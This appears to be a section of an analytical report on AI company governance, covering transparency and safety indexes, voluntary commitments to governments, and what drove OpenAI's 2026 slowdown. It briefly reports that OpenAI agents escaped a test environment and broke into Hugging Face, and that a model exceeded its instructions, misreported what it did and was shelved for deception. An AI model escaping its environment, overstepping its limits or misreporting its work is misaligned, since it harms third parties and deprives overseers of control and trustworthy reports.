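The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by academics led by a team at Stanford University, scores developers out of 100 for what they disclose about their models, including training data, computing power and risks. The average rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to about 40 in 2025, partly because the index added new companies and harder questions. Even so, after two years of promises about transparency, companies still withheld much of the information the index covers. The overall score also doesn't show whether a company is withholding trade secrets or information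 about dangers.

### How companies score against their promises

In July 2023 the White House persuaded seven AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments, including testing models before release and protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Nine more companies signed later. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into a detailed rubric and used it to score all sixteen companies on what they had publicly disclosed.

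OpenAI came first with 83%, while the average was only slightly above half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen got zero. That average measures what companies disclose, not how well they prevent theft, so a company with excellent security that publishes nothing about it gets the same mark as one that leaves its weights on an open server. The researchers rightly object that a promise is worth little if nobody can check it, but companies also have good reasons not to publish security details that could help thieves.

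A high score is not much reassurance either. The company that scored highest in 2025 was the one whose agents broke into Hugging Face a year later. Wang and colleagues assessed whether companies had kept a set of promises from 2023, which did not include keeping their agents inside a test environment.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index assesses more broadly whether companies do enough. For the December 2025 edition, the institute collected evidence on 35 indicators for eight companies, partly through a questionnaire, and a panel of independent experts graded the companies on the American school scale. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. xAI, Meta, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud got a D or D−. No company got better than a D for "existential safety", which covers plans for controlling AGI and superintelligence.

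These grades depend heavily on the judgement of a small panel, and the institute that organised it also campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. A sceptic could fairly suspect that the institute wouldn't publish an index on which every company did well. The order of the companies is more informative than the letter grades. The three with the longest history of publishing on AGI safety score well ahead of the rest, as one would expect with any panel. The low grades for AGI plans are also believable, because AISI says that alignment is not solved, and a company can't have a convincing plan that rests on an unsolved problem.

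### Did the guidance cause any of this?

A company can do what a guideline recommends without having read it. Signs that the guideline influenced the company would include a citation, a person who worked on both the guideline and the company's policy, or a policy change that came soon after the guideline and has no better explanation.

The IEEE chapter is rarely cited. When Schuett and colleagues reviewed related work in 2023, they wrote that there did not seem to be "any independent efforts" to create best practices for organisations trying to build AGI. They mentioned projects by NIST, ISO and the Partnership on AI, an industry and non-profit coalition, but not the IEEE chapter, which had attempted this six years earlier. If specialists writing on the subject had missed or forgotten it, company executives probably had too. The only other sign of its influence is a weak one in Future of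 Privacy Forum's *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* (2019), which opens with calls for review boards for "artificial general intelligence" and "artificial superintelligence", the two terms in the chapter's title. The proposal that follows borrows mainly from the committees that oversee research on dangerous microbes, and it doesn't seem to have led any AI company to set up a review board.

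DeepMind's ethics board influenced the IEEE's guidelines, rather than the other way around. The company agreed to have the board almost three years before the IEEE published version 1, and the committee cited it as an example for others.

Links between the guidelines' sources and the companies are easier to find. Dario Amodei was the lead author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, from which the IEEE committee took its list of failures. He now runs Anthropic, which published the first of the safety frameworks in September 2023. His co-author Paul Christiano was later one of Anthropic's trustees. Neither man needed the IEEE draft to learn ideas from his own paper. The overlap suggests that the chapter and the companies' policies both drew on the work of a small group of researchers, which would make them similar even if no one at Anthropic had read *Ethically Aligned Design*.

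Promises to governments are more likely to have influenced companies, and their timing allows a rough test. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all published their frameworks before the Seoul commitments, so those commitments can't have caused them. OpenAI (2025) reported on its Seoul commitments by pointing to a framework it had published in December 2023, five months before it made them. But Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published theirs in the first ten or eleven days of February 2025, as the Paris deadline arrived, and that timing is hard to explain without the deadline. An earlier government request may have helped prompt even OpenAI's framework. OpenAI's statement for the British summit of November 2023, summarised in AGORA's *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk*, described the framework as work in progress and reported progress on the White House commitments.

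A voluntary promise made in front of governments, with a deadline, can get companies to publish a framework. But several signatories missed the deadline, and following a framework is much harder than publishing it.

Companies' responses to law are the most clearly documented. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit California's law and the EU code (OpenAI, 2026).

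OpenAI says in the framework that it will keep using its older Preparedness Framework where its own practices go beyond what the law requires. The law therefore made the company write down part of its existing approach for regulators and add subjects such as harmful manipulation. The legislators had borrowed the idea of a published framework from the companies. Schuett and colleagues had sketched this route in 2023, with companies experimenting, best practices emerging, standards bodies adopting them, and lawmakers putting them into law. An ethics guideline could influence any of these steps, but the companies' own policies and the summits seem to have been the main influences in this case.

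Incidents explain the sudden changes of 2026 better than any document. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for slowing down, the attack on Hugging Face and early signs that Astra might reach the Critical level. The framework deserves some credit for the second reason because it defined that level. But the threshold had been in place for some time, and OpenAI tightened its test environments only after agents had escaped from one. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* likewise cites the company's investigations of that incident and other misaligned activity as the reason the industry needs stronger standards.

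Other pressures arrived in the same few months, which makes it difficult to separate them:

- **Government:** in June the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approve access customer by customer, as Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*. In August Senator Bernie Sanders was threatening action in the Senate, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026).
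- **Staff:** employees resigned and former researchers issued warnings that spread widely online, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.
- **Capacity:** Siddiqui also reports that OpenAI was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, so slowing down may have cost it less than usual.

Staff pressure has the best record of changing what companies do over the longer term. It ended Google's advisory council in nine days and, together with a newspaper-style exposé, OpenAI's non-disparagement terms in about a week. Legal liability can bring change nearly as fast. In August 2025 the parents of a sixteen-year-old who had killed himself sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT, and the company introduced parental controls the following month. The IEEE's committee had appealed to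 the same motive when it told institutions that review boards would protect them from lawsuits.

Competition mostly discourages caution, as the escape clause in OpenAI's framework shows. In September Altman told staff that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rival companies, which would be unnecessary if one company could stop without falling behind. OpenAI has since promised in a policy statement to build voluntary standards with other laboratories, with or without government support, and to work on how to decide when development should slow or stop. But competition can also discourage recklessness. A model that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did is a poor product as well as a dangerous one, and paying customers would soon notice. OpenAI might therefore have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for commercial reasons alone.

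Earlier safety research probably contributed to that decision. OpenAI could reject the model for deception only because its researchers had a way to measure deception and were employed to look for it. Both the method and the jobs grew out of the research that the IEEE's committee summarised in 2016, when few companies ran such tests. But there is no sign that the research reached OpenAI through the committee's chapter.
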